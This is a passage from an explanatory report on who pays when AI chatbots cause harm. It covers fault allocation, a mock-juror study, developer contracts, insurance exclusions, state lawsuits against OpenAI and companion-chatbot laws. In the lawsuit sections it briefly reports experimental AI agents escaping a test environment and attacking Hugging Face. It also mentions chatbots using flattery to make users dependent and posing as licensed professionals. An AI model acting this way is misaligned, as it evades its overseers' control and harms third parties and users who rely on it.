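| Comparative fault, joint and several liability only for a firm with at least 51% of the fault | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
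| Comparative fault, bankrupt firm's share divided among the others | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If both firms can pay, the rules for dividing liability between them do not affect the result. If the start-up is bankrupt, the customer receives only what the developer pays, which can range from $30,000 to $90,000.

Joint and several liability therefore triples what this developer loses by supplying a start-up that cannot pay. This gives the developer a reason to check how its business customers use the model and to turn away the riskiest. But the rule can also be harsh. In an example from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a wealthy defendant who is 1% at fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the other defendant has little money. Despite this risk, the EU's new product liability directive imposes joint and several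 liability when more than one firm is liable.

### When jurors blame the AI

A juror may think the AI itself deserves some of the blame. Since an AI system cannot pay damages, its share has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied who receives that share in a November 2026 experiment with 199 people in the United States, recruited online to act as jurors.

Each participant judged two of four written scenarios. In one, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems followed an AI-written weight-loss plan that a friend had given him. In the other two, an AI system leaked an author's unpublished manuscript and an AI agent deleted a business's data. The experiment had three phases:

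1. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the remaining three.
3. Participants learned some of the legal rules on dividing a loss and answered once more, while a calculator showed what their percentages meant in dollars.

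Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often when the scenario made the deployer partly responsible. Participants gave the AI some fault in 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the fake kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

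What happened to that blame in the second phase is harder to summarise. Three participants began with identical answers about the manuscript and then went different ways:

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
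| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Participant C moved blame to the victim and the user and even reduced the deployer's share.

If the deployer should take all the blame for what the AI did wrong, both B and C shifted blame to the wrong people, and blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had faulted the AI (73%). If proportional scaling is acceptable, only C shifted blame, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). A larger sample would not narrow this range, because it comes from a disagreement about who should answer for an AI.

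The 73% figure is more relevant where courts treat a chatbot's answers as its operator's own conduct, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* and the judges in Hamm did. American law already does something similar with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% was enough to make the employer jointly and severally liable. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people actively move blame away from a company. With a $100,000 loss and comparative fault, B's revision would cost the victim $2,000 and C's would cost $15,000.

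By the stricter measure, blame shifted only to the user in 31 judgments, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. A shift to the user costs the victim money mainly if the user cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that the victim could collect the user's share from the deployer. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts to the victim, and that it could burden smaller AI companies.

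One objection to such a rule is that sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase suggests that this is uncommon. After learning about a rule with a cut-off, participants moved a party across it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without one. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, though the combined data show a small shift of about four percentage points in the victim's favour. A few revisions look deliberate, such as when one participant cut a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim.

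Real juries may behave differently. Jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then persuade one another, whereas these participants each read a short description alone. A real verdict form would not list the AI, so listing it in the experiment may have created some of the blame it received. Every participant also learned in the second phase that the AI could not bear fault. Without a comparison group that simply answered twice, we can't tell how much of the change came from participants just reconsidering their answers. The victim and the user were also different people in these scenarios, while the pharmacy's customer is both.

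### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The experiment treated the company behind the AI as one party. Where the developer and the deployer are separate companies, Nguyen and colleagues expect them to agree by contract on how to split the loss. Colorado has limited such contracts in one kind of case.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's earlier AI Act. It concerns automated systems that materially influence important decisions about a person, such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. If someone sues under state law because such a decision was discriminatory, the court must decide each developer's and deployer's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The act does not expand joint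 and several liability beyond existing law.

The act also voids contract terms that make one firm pay damages for the other's acts or omissions in these cases. A developer can still rely on such a term if it supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the system for something the developer never offered it for. Both firms may insure themselves.

The law firm Goodwin expects these liability rules to encourage some measures that Colorado's new act no longer requires, including impact assessments and risk management frameworks (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). That is plausible, because a firm that cannot pass on its share of the fault will want evidence that the share is small, although law firms also earn fees from work on such measures.

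The act will rarely apply to the statements in this report's examples, because a wrong answer about medicines or exit fees is not discrimination. The act also exempts technology that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output for them. The act would cover a landlord's chatbot that scores rental applicants, but one that only describes the flat could qualify for the exemption. The exemption requires a written policy but does not require a filter to enforce it.

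### What the developers' contracts do

Elsewhere, developers and deployers are largely free to decide who bears a loss, and developers write the standard terms. An indemnity is a promise to cover another firm's damages and legal costs if someone sues that firm. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
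|---|---|---|
| Most that the developer owes the deployer | Fees from the past 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Fees from the past 12 months, except for indemnities |
| Lawsuits the developer covers for the deployer | Intellectual property claims, with exclusions | Intellectual property claims, with exclusions |
| Lawsuits the deployer covers for the developer | Claims related to the deployer's application, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to the deployer's inputs or its breach of the usage rules |
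| Accuracy | No guarantee; the deployer must evaluate answers | No guarantee; the deployer must evaluate answers and warn its users |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's more recent terms include the same 12-month limit and arbitration requirement. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

Neither developer promises to cover a deployer's losses from false or defamatory answers or from injuries. Suppose the pharmacy start-up pays $12,000 a year for its model. If it compensates the customer in full and then claims against the developer, it can normally recover at most $12,000 under the contract. It may recover nothing, because both agreements also exclude most indirect losses. Anthropic applies its limit to negligence and strict liability as well as to breach of contract. Arbitration also keeps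 such disputes private, so other deployers learn less about which models cause problems.

The customer never agreed to the developer's business terms, so they do not reduce what he can claim from the developer. But if he collects from the developer, the OpenAI terms may let the developer demand the money back from the start-up, because the claim relates to the start-up's application. Courts often require clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's own carelessness, so it is uncertain whether the start-up would have to cover the developer's 30%.

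People who use a developer's own chatbot agree to its terms. OpenAI caps its liability to a ChatGPT user at $100 or what the user paid in the past twelve months, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. A court may refuse to enforce such a cap after a serious injury, and the EU directive does not allow one for the harm the directive covers. The cap probably matters most for small financial losses, where it gives users another reason not to sue.

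OpenAI's terms for its personal agents, called dots, put more of the risk on users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, make users responsible for their agents' actions and purchases and for supervising the agents appropriately. Someone whose agent orders the wrong washing machine is supposed to raise the error with the bank or payment provider. Users therefore bear the loss from mistakes that only close supervision would catch, although people mostly use such agents to avoid supervising a task.

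### Safeguards the contract tells deployers to keep

OpenAI's terms do give deployers an incentive to use safeguards. Its promise to cover copyright and similar claims over a model's output does not apply if the deployer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. A deployer that switches off a filter against copied text therefore risks losing that protection. It loses no such protection by switching off a filter against false medical advice, because OpenAI never promised to cover claims over that advice.

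The main agreement also forbids deployers from bypassing OpenAI's protective measures. A deployer that does so has to cover OpenAI for resulting lawsuits and can no longer rely on the agreement's exclusion of indirect losses. These terms discourage deployers from removing OpenAI's safeguards but don't reward them for adding their own, such as a check against a drug database.

Anthropic requires deployers to tell users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. That may be sensible for a general research assistant, but it is awkward for the phone company, which would have to warn customers not to trust its chatbot about its own fees. Such a notice probably would not defeat a claim over the false "yes", for the reasons the courts gave in *Moffatt* and Hamm. The term therefore leads firms to adopt a warning that is easier to justify than to rely on for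 protection.

### Who has both the cost and the power to prevent harm

A long-standing idea in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The standard contracts mostly leave the loss with the deployer. That is right for the exit fee, because the phone company can check each answer against its own terms.

This allocation works less well for errors that come from the model. Suppose a rented model becomes more likely to affirm a user's despair as a conversation gets longer. A deployer can add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model, and a single correction would protect every deployer's users. The developer also sees problems across thousands of businesses, whereas a small deployer may learn of the danger only when one of its users gets hurt. Yet under the contract, the deployer bears most of the cost as long as it can pay.

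Gabison and Xian point to a possible answer in the Coase theorem, which holds that if the law makes clear who is liable and bargaining costs are low, firms can trade the risk until it rests with whoever can handle it best. For instance, a deployer could pay the developer a higher fee for an indemnity against injuries the model causes. A large bank may be able to negotiate this, but a start-up normally accepts the developer's posted terms and pays the same price per token whether or not it checks the model's answers. The law is also unclear, because no court has decided how much of the fault for a harmful conversation belongs to the developer.

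OpenAI's copyright indemnity suggests a better contract, in which a developer would cover certain injury claims for deployers that keep its crisis filter switched on. This would give deployers a reason to use the filter and the developer a reason to make it work. But injury claims may be much larger and less predictable than the developer is willing to accept.

### How insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive

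Insurers could also reward safeguards through lower premiums. In the earlier example, a $60,000 crisis safeguard cuts the companion chatbot's yearly chance of a $10 million award from 2% to 0.5%. An insurer that covers the whole award would expect to pay $150,000 a year less with the safeguard. If the insurer lowers the premium by that amount, the firm buys the safeguard, but if the premium stays the same, the firm would spend $60,000 and save nothing.

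Economists call this second problem moral hazard. A deductible, the part of a claim that the firm must pay itself, reduces it. But a firm with a deductible has the same incentive as a firm with only that much money to lose. Under strict liability, the safeguard would therefore pay for itself only if the deductible were at least $4 million, and a firm that could afford that might not need much insurance.

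An insurer can charge careful firms less than careless ones only if it can tell them apart. A crisis filter is harder to inspect than a building's sprinklers, because its value depends on settings that the firm can change the day after it buys the policy. Claims data also accumulate slowly. An insurer that covered 50 firms like this one, all without the safeguard, would expect about one award a year, so it would take a long time to learn from awards alone which filters work.

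### The AI exclusions of January 2026

Many insurers have so far covered AI by accident, because older policies did not mention it. That is changing. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the industry uses. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers three optional exclusions, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

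| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a separate policy for products |

The pharmacy start-up would have no cover for its customer's hospital stay if its general liability policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion. The phone company would have no cover for its chatbot accusing a repair shop of fraud if its policy included either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. Neither exclusion affects the exit fee, because general liability policies normally do not cover purely financial losses. Firms buy separate professional or technology policies for those.

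CG 40 48, published as Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, so a firm loses that cover however carefully it checks its chatbot's answers. Some insurers exclude more. According to Independent Agent, Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI "by any person or entity", which could exclude claims over a supplier's chatbot as well as the policyholder's own.

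An insurance exclusion can strengthen a wealthy firm's incentive to prevent harm, since the firm now pays for all of it. If the firm has few assets, the exclusion mainly leaves injured people uncompensated.

It is unclear how many policies contain the new exclusions, because the sources cited here give no count. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to fill the gap and benefits if buyers believe this. Gallagher, an insurance broker, also benefits from worried clients, but its *What construction companies should know* says only that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to using them. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers now address AI explicitly, more often by excluding it than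 by covering it.

### Policies that cover AI errors

According to Independent Agent, Testudo planned to launch a policy at the end of 2025 that would cover most of the harms in this report, including defamation, bodily injury, the disclosure of private data and financial loss from a chatbot's negligent misstatement. Testudo aims the policy at companies that use other firms' AI systems, such as customer service chatbots. Testudo does not yet insure developers, or firms that modify a model to build their own product. The phone company could probably buy the policy, but the pharmacy start-up might not qualify if it had customised its model. Munich Re and Armilla also offer cover for generative AI.

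Testudo promises that its policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to sell, but an insurer that does not test a chatbot will struggle to tell whether its answers are accurate. The insurer could still use a questionnaire or ask for the firm's own test results. However, a firm can produce such evidence more easily for a safeguard that exists on paper than for one that works, so an insurer that relies on it may reward defensible measures more than protective ones. Testudo also offers reports on a client's exposure and monitoring of AI lawsuits, which help brokers and clients understand legal risk but do not measure how often a chatbot is wrong.

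There appears to be no published evidence that premiums for AI cover fall when a firm adds a filter, a fact-check or a human reviewer. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the new standard wording is an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risks. The wording may help insurers define the risk, but it is an exclusion and doesn't set a price. A separate AI policy gives firms a reason to install safeguards only if the premium depends on those safeguards.

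An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over its policyholder's right to recover from others, but the limits in the policyholder's contracts still apply. If the pharmacy's insurer paid the customer and then pursued the developer, its claim would be subject to the same $12,000 limit. Insurance for deployers therefore passes little of the cost of model errors back to the companies that train the models.

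### Where the $100,000 ends up

Fault rules, contracts and insurance interact. Suppose the pharmacy start-up has $20,000 of its own money, and its contract makes it cover the developer in full for lawsuits over the start-up's application. Any policy that covers AI has a $5,000 deductible and also pays what the start-up owes the developer under that contract. The customer is 10% at fault and collects from the start-up first.

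| | Customer bears | Start-up pays | Developer pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers AI, either liability rule | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Policy excludes AI, joint and several liability | $10,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Policy excludes AI, several liability | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

If the start-up is insured, the developer pays nothing, even though the jury assigned it 30% of the fault. The developer pays only if the start-up has neither insurance nor money, and the liability rule then determines whether the rest of the loss falls on the developer or the customer. Developers in states with joint and several liability therefore have a reason to require deployers to carry insurance that covers AI. More victims would then be paid, but both firms could have less reason to correct the answer about the two medicines unless the insurer tests the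 chatbot or adjusts the premium.

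## State enforcement, safety claims and statutory checklists

A private lawsuit requires someone who was hurt, noticed the harm, and thought suing was worth the trouble. A state attorney general can sue without such a person, usually under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. By early December 2026, at least twelve US states had sued OpenAI. Several legislatures have also passed laws requiring chatbots to have specific safeguards.

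### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general can demand a company's documents before filing a case, whereas a private claimant normally has to file and reach discovery first. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The subpoena was part of a multistate investigation that became public in June 2026, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

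In court, the state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It does not have to find a consumer who believed the claim and lost money. The phone company in the earlier example avoids most private suits because losses go unclaimed, but the state could still sue it.

Courts can also count penalties per violation. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October seek up to $50,000, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the state's November claim at $2.035 billion. That would be 81,400 violations at Oregon's usual maximum of $25,000 each.

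Statutes rarely define what counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation, counting misleading communications such as brochures rather than injured patients. In a chatbot case, a state could count every advertisement, every user who saw one, or every false answer.

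The phone company's $100,000 check would prevent 4,000 false answers a year but save only $8,800 in private claims. If a court would impose $100 per false answer, the check pays for itself once the yearly chance of a successful state lawsuit exceeds about 23%. At $10,000 per answer, a chance of about one in 440 is enough. But attorneys general have limited staff and tend to pursue famous companies, so a medium-sized phone company may reasonably think its risk is close to zero.

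A settlement can also require safeguards, which an award of damages cannot. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives the sum as $16.7 billion.) The safety terms bound only Meta, which therefore had a reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs, and it quickly urged them to adopt similar terms.

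Very large penalties, like very large damages, lose their effect on a firm that cannot pay them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States and argues that any lawyer would now consider how a bankruptcy might proceed. Oregon's claim alone would not bankrupt OpenAI, since it is about 0.25% of the company's reported $850 billion valuation.

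### When a safety claim is the violation

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. According to Orlando Weekly, the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which reads "Built with safety in mind", and the state begins its own text with "Not so" to dispute that claim.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. The marketing includes posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, advertisements in which it helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, posts about managing one's healthcare, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida cites a study in which about 45% of AI answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That figure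 covers several companies' chatbots and only news questions, so it does not measure ChatGPT's error rate on other subjects, such as farming.

Florida also alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI does warn users, and those warnings helped it defeat the defamation claim in *Walters*. But someone who signs up because of an advertisement sees the warning only after signing up. If a company advertises its chatbot as an expert and then tells users not to rely on it, a plaintiff may use each statement to discredit the other.

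The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims that the products were safe. The states say a façade of safety included the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. They also point to guardrails that users can easily get around.

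Arizona's complaint has five counts, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises. Only some depend on what OpenAI promised:

| Arizona's allegation | Could OpenAI avoid it by promising less? |
|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings | Yes |
| Hiding the use of flattery and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent | No, it would have to disclose or change the behaviour |
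| An inherently dangerous and addictive design without adequate age checks or testing | No |
| Unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Mostly no |
| Hiding incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked others | Partly, but it would also have to disclose the incidents |

The statements in the first row differ in how easily a court could find them false. Judges often treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and "built with safety in mind" comes close to that. The statement that people review dangerous conversations is specific, and a state can check it against staffing records. OpenAI's promise to alert parents of teenagers in danger is equally specific, and Fowler's test of it shows how a state might try to disprove it.

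A chatbot's own words can also be deceptive. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law proceed because the characters allegedly presented themselves as real people or licensed professionals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). A filter that stops a chatbot from calling itself a therapist directly addresses this claim and is one of the cheaper safeguards. The article, by the lawyer Lena Kempe, recommends constantly reminding users that they are talking to an AI and keeping records of test results for use in a lawsuit or investigation.

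Texas sued later in October, also over ChatGPT's safety and its appeal to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November over OpenAI's own tests. In July, experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A company that advertises how closely it monitors its chatbot could face the same argument, although this case does not concern chatbot answers.

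A year earlier, after the Raine family sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had called himself "encouraged" by OpenAI's response on children's safety (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). That cooperation did not prevent a later lawsuit on a different subject.

### OpenAI's reply

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It cites its parental controls, break reminders and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

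These figures support the argument that ChatGPT is useful to most teenagers, which matters when a court weighs benefits against risks. They provide little information about the small number who talk to it for hours, who are the ones in the lawsuits. "Industry-leading" is also a new safety claim, which OpenAI will need to support with a comparison to other companies' products if it repeats the claim in advertising.

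The company wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Such policies would obviously serve its interests, but it also has a reasonable argument for them. If only ChatGPT has to refuse risky conversations, some teenagers will move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

### Do more, or promise less?

A company whose safety claim is false can improve its product to match the claim or stop making the claim. Suppose a companion app advertises that its filter detects 95% of messages about suicide, but the filter detects only 70%. Keeping the false claim would cost an expected $500,000 a year in penalties, and improving the filter would cost $300,000. The best choice depends on how much profit the claim brings in.

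| Yearly result | Claim brings in $200,000 | Claim brings in $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim and the weak filter | –$300,000 | –$100,000 |
| Keep the claim and improve the filter | –$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Drop the claim and keep the weak filter | $0 | $0 |

The company improves its filter only if the claim is worth more than the cost of making it true. Otherwise it removes the claim from its website. This makes its users no safer, although parents who would have trusted the claim may now be more careful.

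However, enforcement can raise the value of honest claims. If false claims become expensive, customers have more reason to believe the claims companies still make, and a careful company has a better chance of earning back what it spends on safeguards.

Two older settlements required companies to support or explain their performance claims but set no maximum error rate. DoNotPay sold an AI service as a "robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that it had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's. In 2025 the company accepted an order to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of medical records to hospitals, had advertised a rate of severe false statements below one in 100,000. In its 2024 settlement with Texas, it agreed to explain how it calculated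 such figures or have an independent auditor support them. The settlements gave both companies a new reason to test their products, but only if they wanted to keep advertising how well those products performed.

Some of the orders that states now seek are stronger. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. It also wants to bar the company from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could comply with the first order by saying nothing about safety, but not the second. The October suits seek court-ordered safeguards as well as penalties (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). Zweifel-Keegan reports that some of the requested orders could halt the testing of advanced models until safeguards are in place.

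States can also avoid the problem by adding claims that don't depend on marketing. Florida's ten counts include two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Consumer protection law can also reach companies that make no safety claims. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Many states use a similar test. The test resembles the Hand formula, but it counts injuries to all consumers, including those who would never sue. If courts apply it seriously to chatbots, it gives companies a much stronger reason to install safeguards than the ban on false claims does.

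### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and details of privacy policies, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes. The FTC could use these documents to compare what each company told the public with what its own staff knew.

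Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). A subpoena does not allege wrongdoing, and the FTC appears not to have brought a case against either company by early December.

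This investigation is separate from the FTC's inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, which began in September 2025 with orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The FTC issued those orders under its power to study an industry, while the 2026 demands are a step towards possible enforcement.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It normally obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order that requires regular testing of a crisis filter could therefore matter more than the initial payment. If the order only forbids false claims, the company could comply by promising less.

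### California's SB 243 and New York's companion law

A statute can require a safeguard whether or not the company advertises one. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The table describes SB 243 as signed in October 2025.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time | Those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
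| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours while it continues |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services, with details on the company's website | Reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
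| Users the company knows are minors | A break reminder every three hours, and reasonable measures against sexual images and encouragement to sexual conduct | No separate duties |
| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | None |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
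| Who may sue | Anyone whom a violation has injured | The attorney general |

Neither law applies to the phone company's chatbot, because both exempt chatbots used only for customer service. California's definition may well cover ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship as well as for work.

The two penalties create different incentives. A New York company that ignored the law for a year would owe at most about $5.5 million if the court counted one violation a day. That could bankrupt a start-up but would be a minor expense for OpenAI. In California, exposure grows with the number of users. If an app failed to send a required reminder to 10,000 minors, one violation each at the $1,000 minimum would cost $10 million. But each minor would have to show an actual injury, and it isn't clear that missing a reminder to take a break counts. If courts decide that it doesn't, the minimum will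 rarely apply to the duties that are easiest to check.

Complying with SB 243 does not protect a company from other claims, since the statute preserves duties under existing law. A violation may help an injured family's case, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

Washington and Oregon passed their own companion-chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also let injured people sue, and they restrict manipulative techniques for keeping minors in a conversation. A company can display a required helpline number with a few lines of code, but it has to change how the model responds if it is to keep a chatbot from making a teenager feel guilty about leaving.

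### Are checklists a good idea?

A statutory checklist specifies what a company must do, which removes much of the uncertainty about the standard of care and lets a small company comply without hiring an expert. Competitors have the same duty, so no company loses business by being the only one to interrupt users. The state also does not have to prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented a death.

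The main weakness of a statutory checklist is that it requires measures rather than results. SB 243 requires a protocol for self-harm but sets no minimum detection rate, so a filter that misses half of all users in danger might comply. From 2027, companies will report how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean the filter works well, it raises many false alarms, or the chatbot worsens users' distress. The state would learn far more from the share of test conversations in which the filter failed.

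The three-hour reminder has a similar problem, since by OpenAI's figures the average teenager would not reach it in a week of use. It may help the few who chat for three hours at a time, but a conversation can become dangerous much sooner.

SB 243's extra duties toward minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to ask users their age. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap. Starting in 2027, it requires operating systems and app stores to send apps a user's age group, and the law then treats an app's developer as knowing it.

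The duty to publish the protocol may be the most useful one. Because the law requires a company to describe its safeguard, the company can no longer choose to promise less, and an attorney general can sue if the description is false.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour instead protects a firm from liability if it has taken the listed steps. Existing safe harbours are fairly narrow.

Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, among other things. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or through feedback, or if it finds one in an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This gives companies a reason to look for violations, which the law on monitoring often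 fails to do. But the defence applies only to claims under the act, and few companies would violate the ban on encouraging self-harm, because it requires intent. Texas sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, where the defence appears to be no help.

Under Utah's safe harbour for mental-health chatbots, a supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it has filed a policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed professionals took part in development, how the supplier tests the chatbot before and after release, and how it responds when a user may be in danger. Colorado's first AI act would have given companies a defence for following NIST's framework, but the state replaced that act before it took effect.

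Supporters argue that safe harbours make careful firms' costs predictable and let them test with less fear of creating evidence against themselves. A framework can also change faster than a statute.

The objection is that a framework like NIST's describes a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks but sets no limit on how many users in crisis a filter may miss. The companion-chatbot company in the earlier example buys its $60,000 crisis safeguard because it saves $150,000 a year in expected liability. If the company could avoid all liability by writing the required policies for $40,000, the safeguard would no longer save it any money, and it would skip it. Its users would then face the higher risk of serious injury, and anyone injured would have no claim.

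A better safe harbour would require the company to show how its safeguard performed in independent tests, and would protect it only against claims over dangers those tests covered. A weaker protection may also be enough, in which compliance creates only a presumption of reasonable care and a family could still win by showing that the company knew its filter was failing. The EU's product liability directive gives companies less protection than either, since a company that follows mandatory safety rules can still lose.

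### Federal proposals in early December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI, if the developer publishes how its model works and what its limits are. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, and would do little for a company that offers its chatbot directly to the public. Neither bill appears to have become law.

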